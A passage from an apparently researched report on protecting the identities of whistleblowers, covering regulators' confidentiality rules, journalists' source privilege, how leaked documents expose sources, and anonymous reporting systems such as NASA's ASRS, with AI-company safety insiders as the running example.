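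The SEC's confidentiality rule has limits an insider could easily miss. It protects only people who submit information through the SEC's official procedure, so an informal conversation with someone they know at the agency may not count. The SEC can also share identifying information with prosecutors, other regulators and foreign authorities if it decides this is necessary to enforce the law and protect investors. American recipients must keep the information confidential on the same terms, but foreign ones need only give whatever assurances the SEC considers appropriate. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto advises whistleblowers to ask that the confidentiality requirements continue to apply if the SEC refers their case to another agency.

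Under US freedom of information law, anyone can request federal records, including a company that wants to know who reported it. A separate provision of Section 21F exempts identifying information from such requests. The US commodity markets regulator has a confidentiality duty with the same basic test, set out in eCFR's *§ 165.4 Confidentiality*.

### The accused person's rights

A manager accused in a report may lose his job or face prosecution, so he needs a fair chance to answer, which includes knowing what he is accused of. He has a weaker claim to know who reported it, but sometimes he cannot defend himself without that information.

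EU data protection law lets people request the personal data that an organisation holds about them, along with any available information about its source. A report that accuses a manager by name contains his personal data, so he might learn who wrote it through an ordinary request, without waiting for a trial. Recital 84 of the EU's whistleblower directive allows member states to restrict this right where necessary to prevent attempts to identify the insider. An organisation should not use the restriction to refuse the whole request. It can usually tell the manager what the allegation is while withholding the source and any detail that only the source could have known.

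Confidentiality is a harder problem in court, because a judge may punish the accused person based on the insider's report. Article 16(2) of the directive allows disclosure of the insider's identity if it is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of the defence. Section 21F allows disclosure when the law requires the SEC to give the information to a defendant in a public case. It also does not stop American prosecutors from showing the evidence to potential witnesses or defendants during a criminal investigation, before charging anyone. In Australia, nobody has to reveal the insider's identity to a court or tribunal unless disclosure is needed to make the whistleblower protections work or the court thinks it necessary in the interests of justice. The insider may also be able to ask the court for an order protecting her identity.

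The Australian approach is the best of the three, because a judge must consider whether the name is necessary in the particular case. That depends mainly on how the prosecution or regulator uses the insider's report. If she reported a missing test and the company's own records confirm that nobody ran it, the defendant can dispute the records without knowing who drew attention to them. If the case rests on her memory of the defendant privately telling her to hide a result, he should be able to question her about it, because she may have misheard him or have a grudge. Regulators can therefore protect insiders by using their reports as leads and building the case on other evidence.

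Trump put the case for the accused simply when he said he deserved to meet his accuser. By then the White House had published its own record of the call, and officials later testified about the wider events under their own names, so Congress could judge his conduct without relying on the complainant's word. The complainant's possible bias was a fair question. The inspector general had looked into it and found some signs of a political preference, but still judged the complaint credible. An official who knows the insider's name can examine her motives and report the result without identifying her. That will not satisfy an accused person who distrusts the official, and a court may then have to decide.

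If disclosing an insider's identity is unavoidable, she needs to know beforehand. Article 16(3) of the directive requires the authorities to inform her first and explain their reasons in writing, unless this would jeopardise the investigation or the court case. Neither section 21F(h)(2) nor section 1317AAE has a similar requirement. A warning gives her time to consult a lawyer, ask the court to limit who learns her name, and prepare her family. David Kelly could do none of these in the minutes before reporters reached his house. The European exception for investigations should rarely apply, because an insider who reported a company has little reason to alert it that the authorities are about to act.

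The directive also protects the identity of the person accused. Article 22 requires authorities to keep that person's name confidential while they investigate, because a false or mistaken report can ruin a reputation before anyone has checked it. Keeping both names confidential also makes an investigation harder to trace back to its source, because colleagues who know which manager is under investigation can start asking who had quarrelled with him.

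### What a breach costs

Australia has the heaviest stated penalties of the three. Under the 2019 Act, revealing an insider's identity is an offence punishable by up to six months in prison, a fine or both. The Act also set civil penalties of up to A$200,000 for individuals and A$1 million for companies, which Australia soon raised. A policy published by the accounting firm William Buck (2021) gives the new maximums as 5,000 penalty units for individuals and 50,000 for companies, or more for companies with a high turnover. The government adjusts the value of a penalty unit over time. Mondaq puts it at A$330 in 2025, which would make the maximums A$1.65 million and A$16.5 million.

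These sums should deter companies, but an insider cannot seek or collect them. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Mount v Dover Castle Metals* (2025), a former chief executive sued his company and three of its directors, partly for breaching confidentiality. HSF Kramer explains that only ASIC can seek civil penalties for such a breach, and the insider cannot obtain compensation for it. An insider can ask the court to declare that the breach occurred, or claim compensation under a different section if someone harmed them because of their disclosure. An insider whose name has leaked, but who has not yet suffered provable harm, therefore depends on ASIC to act.

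Section 21F protects an insider less against an official who reveals her name than against an employer that retaliates. She can sue the employer and, if she wins, get her job back with double back pay. But the section states no penalty for an SEC employee who breaches the duty of confidentiality, and it gives the insider no right to sue over the breach. Other laws or the agency's disciplinary rules may apply, but Grassley's question about discipline suggests that even a senator who specialised in the subject was unsure.

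The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that one of the agency's lawyers had disclosed non-public information about a whistleblower, a compliance officer at JPMorgan Chase, to the bank's lawyers. According to POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, the SEC lawyer encouraged the bank's lawyers to use the information against the whistleblower in a retaliation case. The inspector general recommended disciplinary action, but the SEC lawyer left the agency without being disciplined.

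An agency that leaks an insider's identity has an interest in playing down or denying the leak, so someone outside the agency should investigate and be able to impose a penalty. In the JPMorgan case, the inspector general could only recommend a penalty. Australia has a similar weakness, because an insider whose name leaked from ASIC would have to ask ASIC to seek the civil penalty, unless prosecutors brought a criminal case.

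## Talking to journalists: source protection and its limits

Statutes often require regulators to keep an insider's name secret, but a journalist has usually only promised to do so, and the law helps mainly by letting the journalist keep that promise. *Source protection*, also called journalist's privilege, is a journalist's legal right not to reveal a confidential source. It can stop an employer from getting the name through a court, but it doesn't help an insider whose employer learns the name another way. The insider then needs separate legal protection from punishment for going public, which depends on what she disclosed and whom she told first.

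The safety researcher in the invented case could lose her job even though source protection worked perfectly, because her colleagues guessed that she was the source. The opposite can also happen, if the law forbids an employer to fire an insider but allows a judge to order the reporter to name her.

### The European test

In November 1989 a source telephoned William Goodwin, a trainee journalist at the British magazine The Engineer, and said that a company called Tetra was trying to raise a £5 million loan and expected to lose £2.1 million that year. Goodwin rang Tetra to check. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the figures came from a confidential draft plan that existed in eight numbered copies, one of which had disappeared from an unattended room. Tetra got an injunction against publication, then an order that Goodwin hand over the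 notes identifying his source. He refused, and the High Court fined him £5,000.

British statute already favoured journalists. Section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids courts to demand a source's name unless this is necessary in the interests of justice or national security, or to prevent disorder or crime. But the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read "the interests of justice" broadly. Lord Bridge gave the example of a large employer suffering grave damage from an unidentified disloyal employee. He thought it would be in the interests of justice for the employer to identify that person in order to dismiss him, even if no lawsuit followed.

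The European court disagreed by eleven votes to seven. It held that an order to reveal a source breaches the right to freedom of expression unless "an overriding requirement in the public interest" justifies it. The injunction had already stopped the press from publishing the plan, but Tetra still had legitimate reasons to want the name: to stop the source from telling its customers directly, to claim compensation and to dismiss a disloyal employee. The court decided that these reasons, even together, did not outweigh the public interest in protecting the source.

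The dissenting judges complained that the majority had not assessed Tetra's interests in any detail. They had a point, since the judgment does little more than list those interests and declare them insufficient. For insiders, though, the outcome matters more than the reasoning. The majority found that the source was entitled to protection even though the British courts had seen no legitimate public interest in Tetra's finances. A warning about a dangerous product would have a much stronger claim to protection.

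The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), which took effect in stages, writes similar protection into EU law. Agence Europe's *European University Institute reviews provisions of ‘European Media Freedom Act’* (2025) describes protecting sources as the main aim of Article 4. The article forbids member states from making journalists, or people who regularly work with them and might know their sources, disclose information that could identify a source. It also restricts searches and surveillance aimed at obtaining such information. An exception needs a legal basis, an overriding reason of public interest and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or another independent authority.

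Article 4 covers indirect clues to a source's identity as well as names. But it restricts only states, so an employer can still search its own access logs.

### California's shield law

Many leading AI companies are based in California, which protects journalists strongly. Apple tested that protection after websites published its secret plans for a device for recording music on its computers. It sued the unknown leakers and got permission to subpoena the sites' publishers, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006).

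LawNext's *Bloggers Win Victory in Apple v. Does* (2006) quotes the appeal court's three reasons for blocking the subpoenas. A federal statute on stored communications barred Apple from getting the messages from the email provider. California's shield law, which is part of the state constitution, prevented courts from holding the publishers in contempt for withholding unpublished information. The publishers also had a constitutional privilege against revealing their sources.

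The constitutional privilege is conditional, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and courts weigh five factors from an earlier California case. They consider whether the journalist is a party to the lawsuit, whether the information goes to the heart of the claim, whether the claimant has tried every other way of getting it, how important confidentiality is, and whether the claim looks well founded. The appeal court thought Apple had not done enough to find the leaker by other means.

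A company that wants a reporter's notes must first show that it has tried every other way to get the information, which usually means questioning its employees and examining its records. The rule protects the reporter, but it also encourages the company to search more thoroughly for the source among its staff. The rule is still right, because letting employers go to the reporter first would destroy the protection. But insiders also need limits on internal searches, which the shield law does not provide.

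An AI company could also avoid the shield law by suing an insider in federal court under the federal trade secrets statute, because federal courts apply federal privilege rules to federal claims. The federal appeals court for California recognises a qualified privilege in civil cases, so a journalist there would have some protection, though less than the state constitution offers.

### The federal position in 2026

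The United States has no federal shield law. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury (a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges). The Court has never ruled on a subpoena seeking a reporter's source in a civil case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This veteran TV journalist could go to jail* (2026).

In 2017 Catherine Herridge reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation of the scientist Yanping Chen. The FBI had looked into statements on Chen's immigration forms and whether her school passed on information about the US military, but prosecutors never charged her. Herridge's report included photographs and documents from the case, and Chen sued the government under the Privacy Act, which restricts what agencies may disclose about individuals. In 2023 a judge found that Chen had exhausted all other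 reasonable ways to identify the leaker and ordered Herridge to name her source. When Herridge refused, he fined her $800 a day.

An appeals court upheld the ruling. In August 2026 a judge suspended the fine while Herridge asked the Supreme Court to hear her case, and she got back the $14,400 she had already paid. The news site Arab48 reported that the justices were due to discuss her petition on 4 December 2026. If they refuse to hear it, the fines will resume and she could eventually go to prison, according to *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026). Stern works for a press freedom group that wants the court to take the case.

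Federal prosecutors must also follow internal rules, which the Justice Department loosened in 2025. In a memo, *Updated Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025), the Attorney General wrote that she was rescinding the previous limits to "identify and punish" leakers. The replacement, *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025), keeps several conditions. The Attorney General must approve most subpoenas to journalists, and the government should first make every reasonable attempt to get the information elsewhere. Subpoenas should be narrow, and journalists should normally get advance notice if investigators want their phone or email records from a provider.

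These conditions depend heavily on the Attorney General's judgement. He can delay notice for up to 90 days after investigators receive the records if he finds, for example, a grave risk to national security. He can also authorise subpoenas in a leak investigation when the agency concerned certifies that the leak caused significant harm and that the information was properly classified. Journalists cannot enforce the policy in court, and a prosecutor who skips the required approval risks only internal discipline.

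In 2026 prosecutors used these powers repeatedly. In January the FBI searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone and laptops, according to CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*. Prosecutors later subpoenaed journalists from the Post and The Wall Street Journal to testify before a grand jury. The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ issued subpoenas to force Post, WSJ reporters to testify* reports that prosecutors withdrew the subpoenas after both newspapers challenged them, and that none of the journalists testified.

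In July, prosecutors subpoenaed New York Times reporters two days after the paper published its first article on security concerns about President Trump's new aircraft. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) describes the hearing at which Judge Arun Subramanian asked how a step taken after two days could be a last resort. He said he would cancel the subpoenas if the government did not withdraw them, and the government withdrew them.

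Prosecutors had also asked for phone records going back to 1 January, six months before the articles. The Associated Press' *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (2026) reports that the requests covered those of one reporter's mother, a mental health professional with confidential clients, and two reporters' spouses. Prosecutors said including relatives was a mistake. Phone records can identify a source without the reporter's testimony, and they also list everyone else who called.

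The Times won, but its sources remained at risk because the department said its investigation would continue. IBTimes UK's *Trump Plane Swap Fallout* (2026) relays a CNN report that investigators had asked officials across the administration to hand over their phones.

### An insider's right to go public

Once an employer knows who spoke to the press, European law protects that insider only on certain conditions. Under one of the two routes in Article 15 of the EU whistleblower directive, an insider first reports to an authority, with or without reporting internally beforehand, and can go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

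She can also go straight to the press if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can do the same if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer or someone may destroy the evidence.

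If a company plans to release a dangerous model next week, a safety dissenter may need the urgent route because she can't wait three months. She then has to defend her judgement that the danger was imminent. The slower route protects her only if she has already reported the concern, and that report makes her an obvious suspect when a newspaper publishes the same concern.

Article 15 also covers only breaches of law, as the rest of the directive does. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. The tax arrangements were lawful. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000, partly because they thought the documents revealed too little new information to outweigh the harm to PwC.

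The court applied six criteria from its earlier cases: whether Halet had another effective channel, whether the information was of public interest, whether it was authentic, how much harm the disclosure caused, whether he acted in good faith, and how severe the penalty was. By twelve votes to five, it found that his conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

In *Halet*, the court recognised a public interest in information about unlawful acts, lawful but reprehensible conduct and, in some cases, matters that provoke public debate over whether there is any harm. It gave the most weight to the first category and the least to the last. A lawful decision to skip a safety test could fall into either of the last two, so an insider would have an argument under *Halet* where the directive gives her none, but she could not know beforehand whether a court would accept it. Halet won his case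 more than ten years after giving the journalist the documents.

American protection for talking to the press is weaker, and it depends on who employs the insider. The Whistleblower Protection Act can cover a federal employee who goes to a reporter, if no statute specifically prohibits the disclosure and the information is not classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a journalist that his agency was cancelling protection on overnight flights. The agency learned that he was the source only after he appeared on television in disguise to criticise its dress code. Colleagues recognised his voice, and he admitted the earlier disclosure during the investigation that followed.

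Private employees have less protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at listed companies to federal agencies, Congress or supervisors. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that it did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a newspaper. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that Section 21F, the securities law provision that offers double back pay, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Labour law can protect employees, though not managers, who speak publicly about their own working conditions, but a danger to the public is often not a matter of working conditions.

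An American safety researcher could therefore have almost no protection of her own, even when the reporter she talks to has a strong privilege under California law. Her best defence would be to keep her employer from learning that she was the source.

### How documents defeat both protections

Documents make a story much more convincing, because readers do not have to take an unnamed person's word for it. But documents also let investigators identify a source even if the journalist says nothing. In 1983 Sarah Tisdall, a junior clerk in the British Foreign Office, left The Guardian photocopies of two government memos about plans for handling the arrival of American nuclear missiles at an airbase in England. The newspaper did not know who she was, so she was anonymous in the strict sense.

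When the government demanded its document back, the Guardian relied on section 10, arguing that markings on the photocopy might reveal its source. The government argued that national security required it to find whoever had leaked the memo, and the courts ordered the newspaper to return the copy. The Guardian complied, and the markings led investigators to a Foreign Office photocopier and then to Tisdall. She pleaded guilty under the Official Secrets Act and received a six-month prison sentence in March 1984. The House of Lords rejected the newspaper's final appeal that October, by which time even a victory would have been too late to keep her out of prison.

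European law would now make a similar order harder to obtain. In *Financial Times v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British order requiring several news organisations to give a leaked document to the brewer Interbrew. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Financial Times Ltd and Ors v United Kingdom* explains that this order, like the one against Goodwin, rested on the principle that a person innocently mixed up in wrongdoing must help the victim. The court found a violation, even though Interbrew had not yet used the document to identify anyone. A government invoking national security would have a stronger case than Interbrew had.

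Source protection did not help Reality Winner in 2017, because The Intercept voluntarily showed the government her document, and investigators did not need a reporter's testimony to identify her among the six people who had printed it. American whistleblower law did not protect her either, because it does not cover giving classified documents to the press. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison. The Intercept later acknowledged that its handling of the document had fallen short of its own standards.

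### Officials who brief against an insider

The privilege that protects an insider also protects an official who attacks her in private. Maurice McCabe, a sergeant in Ireland's national police force, had complained that officers were improperly cancelling penalties for driving offences. His superiors knew who he was, and some of them spread an old accusation of sexual abuse against him that prosecutors had rejected years before.

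In 2016 David Taylor, a former head of the police press office, said that he had briefed journalists against McCabe on the orders of the police commissioner, Martin Callinan. Callinan denied it. The Disclosures Tribunal, an official inquiry led by the judge Peter Charleton, investigated the claim. Taylor released the journalists from any promise of confidentiality, but some cited privilege and refused to say whether he had briefed them, and others denied that he had.

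The tribunal nevertheless concluded in its 2018 report that Callinan had conducted a campaign to discredit McCabe with Taylor's active help. It did not accept that Taylor had merely followed orders. Much of the evidence against Callinan came from two members of parliament, the state's chief auditor and a broadcaster, who said he had made allegations about McCabe to them directly.

A similar dispute arose in the United States over a leak that exposed a government critic's wife. In July 2003 the former diplomat Joseph Wilson publicly challenged the government's claims about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium. Eight days later the columnist Robert Novak, citing two senior officials, identified Wilson's wife, Valerie Plame, as a CIA operative. A prosecutor subpoenaed several reporters to find out who had been talking about her.

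Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail before she agreed to testify about her conversations with the vice president's chief of staff, Lewis Libby. A jury convicted Libby of lying to investigators and obstructing justice, and nobody faced charges for the leak itself. Novak's first source turned out to be another official, Richard Armitage, who said he had mentioned Plame carelessly. In *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism*, published in City Journal, Miller writes about what Herridge's case means for the confidentiality of sources.

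### Whether privilege should have an exception

Supporters of an exception can argue that privilege exists to help the public learn what powerful people want to hide. A police chief who spreads a rumour about a sergeant does not need that protection. He has a press office, and he wants to stay unnamed to avoid responsibility. The sergeant may have a right to compensation for retaliation but be unable to prove who spoke, because the only witnesses are the reporters who know.

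Chen's case poses the same problem for defenders of an absolute privilege. The Privacy Act lets her sue the government over a leak, but she cannot pursue the claim without showing that an official was responsible. Stern replies that source confidentiality is too important to sacrifice to one person's claim, which might be worth as little as $1,000. This does not help someone whose reputation the government has wrongly damaged.

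The main argument against an exception is that nobody can reliably sort good sources from bad ones when it matters. An AI company could describe a leak about a skipped test as a smear against the executive who skipped it, and might believe this, just as James Staley believed the letters at Barclays were a smear. Even the Plame leak was ambiguous, since one official may have been gossiping while others wanted to discredit Wilson. Herridge's report exposed a private person's file but also covered a disagreement within the government over whether to charge that person.

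Errors would fall heavily on genuine insiders because they probably outnumber officials who leak smears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that courts hear 100 requests to lift privilege, 10 involving official smears and 90 involving genuine disclosures, and classify 90% of each kind correctly. They would expose 9 officials and 9 genuine insiders. Even a fairly accurate test could therefore make it dangerous to talk to a reporter. An insider would also have to predict, before first calling a reporter, how a judge would later see her motives.

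In *Goodwin* the British government argued that privilege should not protect a source who acts in bad faith or irresponsibly. The European court rejected that argument on the facts, and it later held in the *Financial Times* case that a source's conduct is a factor but can never be decisive alone. When Miller's case reached the federal appeals court, Judge David Tatel instead proposed weighing the harm a leak caused against the value of the information, and he concluded that Miller should testify. His test does not require courts to guess at motives, but a source still cannot know in advance whether a court will protect them.

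A general bad-faith exception to source protection would do more harm than good. A narrow one is defensible if a court applies it only to people who spoke with an organisation's authority, and only to statements that identified or discredited an insider because of her disclosure. The insider should have to provide independent evidence that someone made such statements to the press. The court should first question the organisation's officials under oath and examine the press office's records. If it still needs a reporter's evidence, it can ask the reporter in private whether the speaker represented the organisation, without asking for a name. That answer might be enough to hold the organisation liable.

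Even this version carries a risk, because a reporter who confirms that the company briefed her narrows the list of possible sources. The McCabe inquiry suggests that courts would seldom need to compel such testimony. It reached its main finding without forcing the silent journalists to testify, but it had public powers and witnesses of high standing, which an employee suing a company might lack.

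Newsrooms can reduce the problem by setting limits before they promise confidentiality. A reporter can tell a spokesman that confidentiality will not cover attacks on a named critic or attempts to identify an anonymous one. Changing the terms afterwards breaks a promise that honest sources also rely on, and it can expose the newsroom to a lawsuit. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers promised to keep the campaign adviser Dan Cohen's name secret, then printed it because their editors thought readers should know who was circulating damaging records about an opposing candidate. His employer fired him the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise, and he eventually won $200,000.

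### Newsroom practice on identifying details

Reporters usually know much less than the employer about what would identify an insider, so they should go through the draft with her and ask how many people knew each fact and whether she had raised it at work. In the invented case, she could have warned the reporter that only six people had worked on the test. He might then have credited "people familiar with the company's safety work", if he had more than one source. That description would give readers less reason to believe the story, so he would need to support it with other evidence.

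Quoting a leaked memo exactly can expose the source. An employer that suspects a leak can write two versions of each of six sentences, which makes 64 combinations, enough to give each of 60 readers a different copy. An article that quotes all six sentences identifies the copy it came from. If the versions are spread evenly, quoting three sentences leaves only seven or eight possible readers. A paraphrase avoids this as long as it does not repeat the altered details, such as a date or a rounded number.

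Reporters should keep the original document away from the organisation it came from. To verify it, they can describe its main claims to the organisation, ask an independent expert about the format, or compare it with public records. If they want to publish it, they should retype the relevant passages instead of printing a scan. Retyping makes it harder for readers to check that the document is real, so a newspaper may reasonably decide that it must print a particular document in full. The insider should know about that possibility before she hands the document over.

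Asking for comment is part of fair reporting, but it also reveals to the organisation what has leaked. Goodwin's calls gave Tetra time to obtain an injunction before the article appeared. A reporter can first confirm some of the facts elsewhere, then ask about the substance without reciting figures that appear in only one document. The questions must still be specific enough for the company to correct an error. The reporter should tell the insider beforehand when the call will happen, since her employer may start searching for the source within minutes.

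Editors should also decide in advance how long to keep notes and original documents, and who needs to know the source's name. The Guardian could not have handed over a document it no longer had. It can be a crime to destroy material after a court has demanded it, so destroying material has to be routine from the start.

After publication, nobody in the newsroom should help outsiders rule out possible sources. The BBC's statements about where its source did not work gave officials a reason to say more about David Kelly. A reporter should refuse every question about a source in the same way, including questions from friends and other journalists.

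Finally, reporters should explain how far the law where they work lets them keep a promise of confidentiality. A reporter in California can point to the state's shield law, while one in Washington may face a fine like Herridge's for refusing to name a source. An insider who hears this before disclosing anything can consult a lawyer, choose another recipient, or describe a document instead of handing it over.

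## Reporting systems that reveal less about who reported

A journalist or regulator who promises to protect an insider may have to keep her name secret for years, sometimes against a court order. Some reporting systems give the recipient less to keep secret, for example by never asking for a name or by destroying it once it is no longer needed. Other systems hold a report back until somebody else makes the same complaint, or mix real complaints with false ones so that nobody can tell who complained.

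### What hotlines show about anonymous reports

Many employers already accept anonymous reports through web forms and telephone hotlines. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells such systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55 percent of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, gives a figure of 56 percent of cases.

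The median gives an organisation with ten reports the same weight as one with ten thousand. NAVEX also publishes the anonymous share for each subject, and weighting those shares by the number of reports gives an overall anonymous share of only about 28 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from large organisations, which tend to receive more reports and have lower rates of anonymity.

At the median organisation, investigators confirmed 34 percent of anonymous reports at least in part, compared with 50 percent of named reports. People who hide their names also tend to report different things, so the gap alone doesn't show that they are careless or malicious. Forty percent of discrimination complaints are anonymous, compared with only 8 percent of reports about data privacy. Investigators confirm 32 percent of all discrimination complaints and 74 percent of all data privacy reports,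 perhaps because a misdirected email is easier to prove than a manager's bias.

The way a report arrives matters too, as NAVEX's median figures for 2025 show.

| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Confirmed at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, generally in person | 3% | 60% |

Web forms attract more anonymous reports than hotlines do, yet investigators confirm a larger share of web reports. They confirm the largest share of reports made in person. An investigator can ask questions on the spot, though employees may also be more willing to report face to face when their evidence is strong.

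NAVEX's data makes anonymous reports look better than they are because it leaves out cases with insufficient information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, since investigators can't phone the people who made them. If investigators had to drop 30 of every 100 anonymous reports and 10 of every 100 named ones, they would confirm 24 of the anonymous reports and 45 of the named ones at NAVEX's rates. Anonymous reporters can reduce this problem by logging back in to follow up. At the median organisation, they did so for 31 percent of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26 percent a year earlier.

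The figures do not show how many people would have stayed silent without anonymity, which an employer would need to know to judge its value. Most of the reports are also about other kinds of dispute, and nearly half concern workplace conduct such as incivility and harassment. In health and safety, the closest subject to an AI safety warning, 30 percent of reports are anonymous, and investigators confirm 64 percent of all reports, named or anonymous. But a physical hazard such as a blocked fire exit is much easier to check than a forecast about what a model might do.

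### Why insiders stay silent

Gregory Keating of the law firm Littler expects anonymous reporting to keep increasing unless employers improve their programmes, because employees fear retaliation and losing their jobs. They have some reason to worry, since investigators in NAVEX's data confirmed only 16 percent of retaliation complaints, a lower share than for any other subject. This may be because employees are often wrong about why their employer treated them badly, or because employers are reluctant to find against themselves.

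Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for what had discouraged 30 well-known whistleblowers, drawn at random from two public lists, from speaking up. At least 43 percent feared retaliation, at least 47 percent stood to lose socially, for example because their colleagues disapproved of whistleblowing, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. The true shares could be much higher, because the public record was unclear in many cases. All 30 eventually spoke up, so the figures are at best an indirect guide to people who never did.

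Anonymity can ease an insider's fear of retaliation and of losing friends. But it may increase her doubt that anyone will act on her report, since without contact details she cannot answer questions and may never hear what happened. A system that lets her correspond with an investigator without giving her name deals with both problems better than a one-way form.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Reality Winner later lost it, as did Chelsea Manning, who had sent documents to WikiLeaks. The count of two depends partly on a judgement about Thomas Tamm, a source for The New York Times. Beri and Baker don't treat his anonymity as broken, because he had told the reporters that they did not have to go to jail for him. Four cases are too few to estimate how often anonymity fails, or to compare retaliation against anonymous and named insiders. At least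 57 percent of the whole sample suffered retaliation.

As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the low number who sought anonymity probably reflects which whistleblowers become famous more than what insiders want. A named whistleblower makes a better news story. AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures about AI companies in a single year than named cases in total, which suggests that today's AI insiders behave differently.

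The order in which people reported matters more for designing a reporting system. Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. An insider who uses an anonymous channel only after complaining openly has already given her managers reason to suspect her.

Suppose an AI company lowered the pass mark of a safety test after its model failed, and only five people know. One of them describes this in detail through an anonymous web form of the kind that California law now requires some AI companies to offer. Managers who read the report can narrow the sender down to those five people, even if the form recorded nothing about her, so a reporting system has to control what managers see in order to protect her.

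### How NASA handles reports from pilots

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. According to Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), the United pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the information with other airlines.

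The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted a way to collect and share such warnings. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as having "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" pilots from using a system it ran itself. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which can't fine pilots or take away their licences, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it. The FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), invites reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics "or any other person".

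The report form has an identity strip at the top for the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers. Below it, she describes what happened in her own words. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, both experienced aviation specialists, read each report within five working days. If they find a hazard, they can send an alert without identifying details to whoever can correct it, such as the FAA or an airport. They can do this while NASA still has the reporter's name.

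Analysts also combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to clarify a detail, which they could not do if reports were anonymous. They then remove details that identify people or companies and make dates and times less precise, which Hooey describes as manual work that depends on context. NASA posts the identity strip back to the reporter, deletes its own record of her name and destroys the original report. Only about 7 percent of reports appear, in edited form, in the public database, according to AOPA.

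A pilot's report to the system is confidential at first and becomes anonymous when NASA returns the strip with the pilot's name on it. After that, NASA has no name to leak or hand over to a court.

The returned strip carries a date stamp and is the only proof that the pilot made the report, so she decides whether to show it to anyone. If the FAA discovers by other means that she broke a rule, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found another one against her in the previous five years. A separate regulation forbids the FAA from using the reports in enforcement.

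Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. According to the form, people should not report them to NASA at all. Under an older version of the guidance, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, these reports went to other agencies with the reporter's identity attached. Someone who misjudged which kind of event she had seen could therefore have exposed herself.

### What the aviation record proves

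The system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by its fiftieth anniversary, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). People often respond to the alerts, although NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard and nobody can count the accidents that the resulting changes have prevented. For example, after an alert about a confusing part of Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would repaint and enlarge the cross that marks a closed area and move it closer to the runway edge.

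NASA also states that the system has never breached a reporter's identity. The claim is impressive after so many reports, but it is NASA's own, and an undiscovered breach would not appear in the record. It also covers only disclosures by the system itself. If a chief pilot recognises one of his crews in a published account, the reporter may still be in trouble even though NASA has kept its promise. The regulation on enforcement restricts the FAA and does not mention airlines.

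A large number of reports helps conceal each reporter. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Many crews fly the same approach or use the same confusing chart, so a report about either could have come from any of them. A system for AI companies would have fewer potential reporters at fewer organisations, and an account of an unusual test might fit only one company even if the account didn't name it.

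Hooey says ASRS is not "a whistleblowing system". It is meant to find out why something went wrong, and most reports are useful without blaming anybody. An airport that learns its markings confuse pilots will usually want to repaint them. But the managers who lowered the pass mark already know what they did, so they would learn from an alert only that somebody had talked.

An independent intermediary could still help the insider among the five if it did not simply forward her report to the company. Its most useful tool would be a follow-up call, in which an analyst could ask who else knew about the change, whether she had objected to it, and which company records would prove it without her. He might learn that the test software stores every earlier pass mark and the date of each change. A regulator could then ask all AI developers for the history of their pass marks, and the company's own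 records would reveal the problem.

The intermediary could also warn the whole industry that companies should set pass marks before testing begins, without suggesting that any company had done otherwise. That would protect the insider well, but might achieve little if the managers had acted deliberately. A general warning works better for honest mistakes, such as a faulty test that several companies use.

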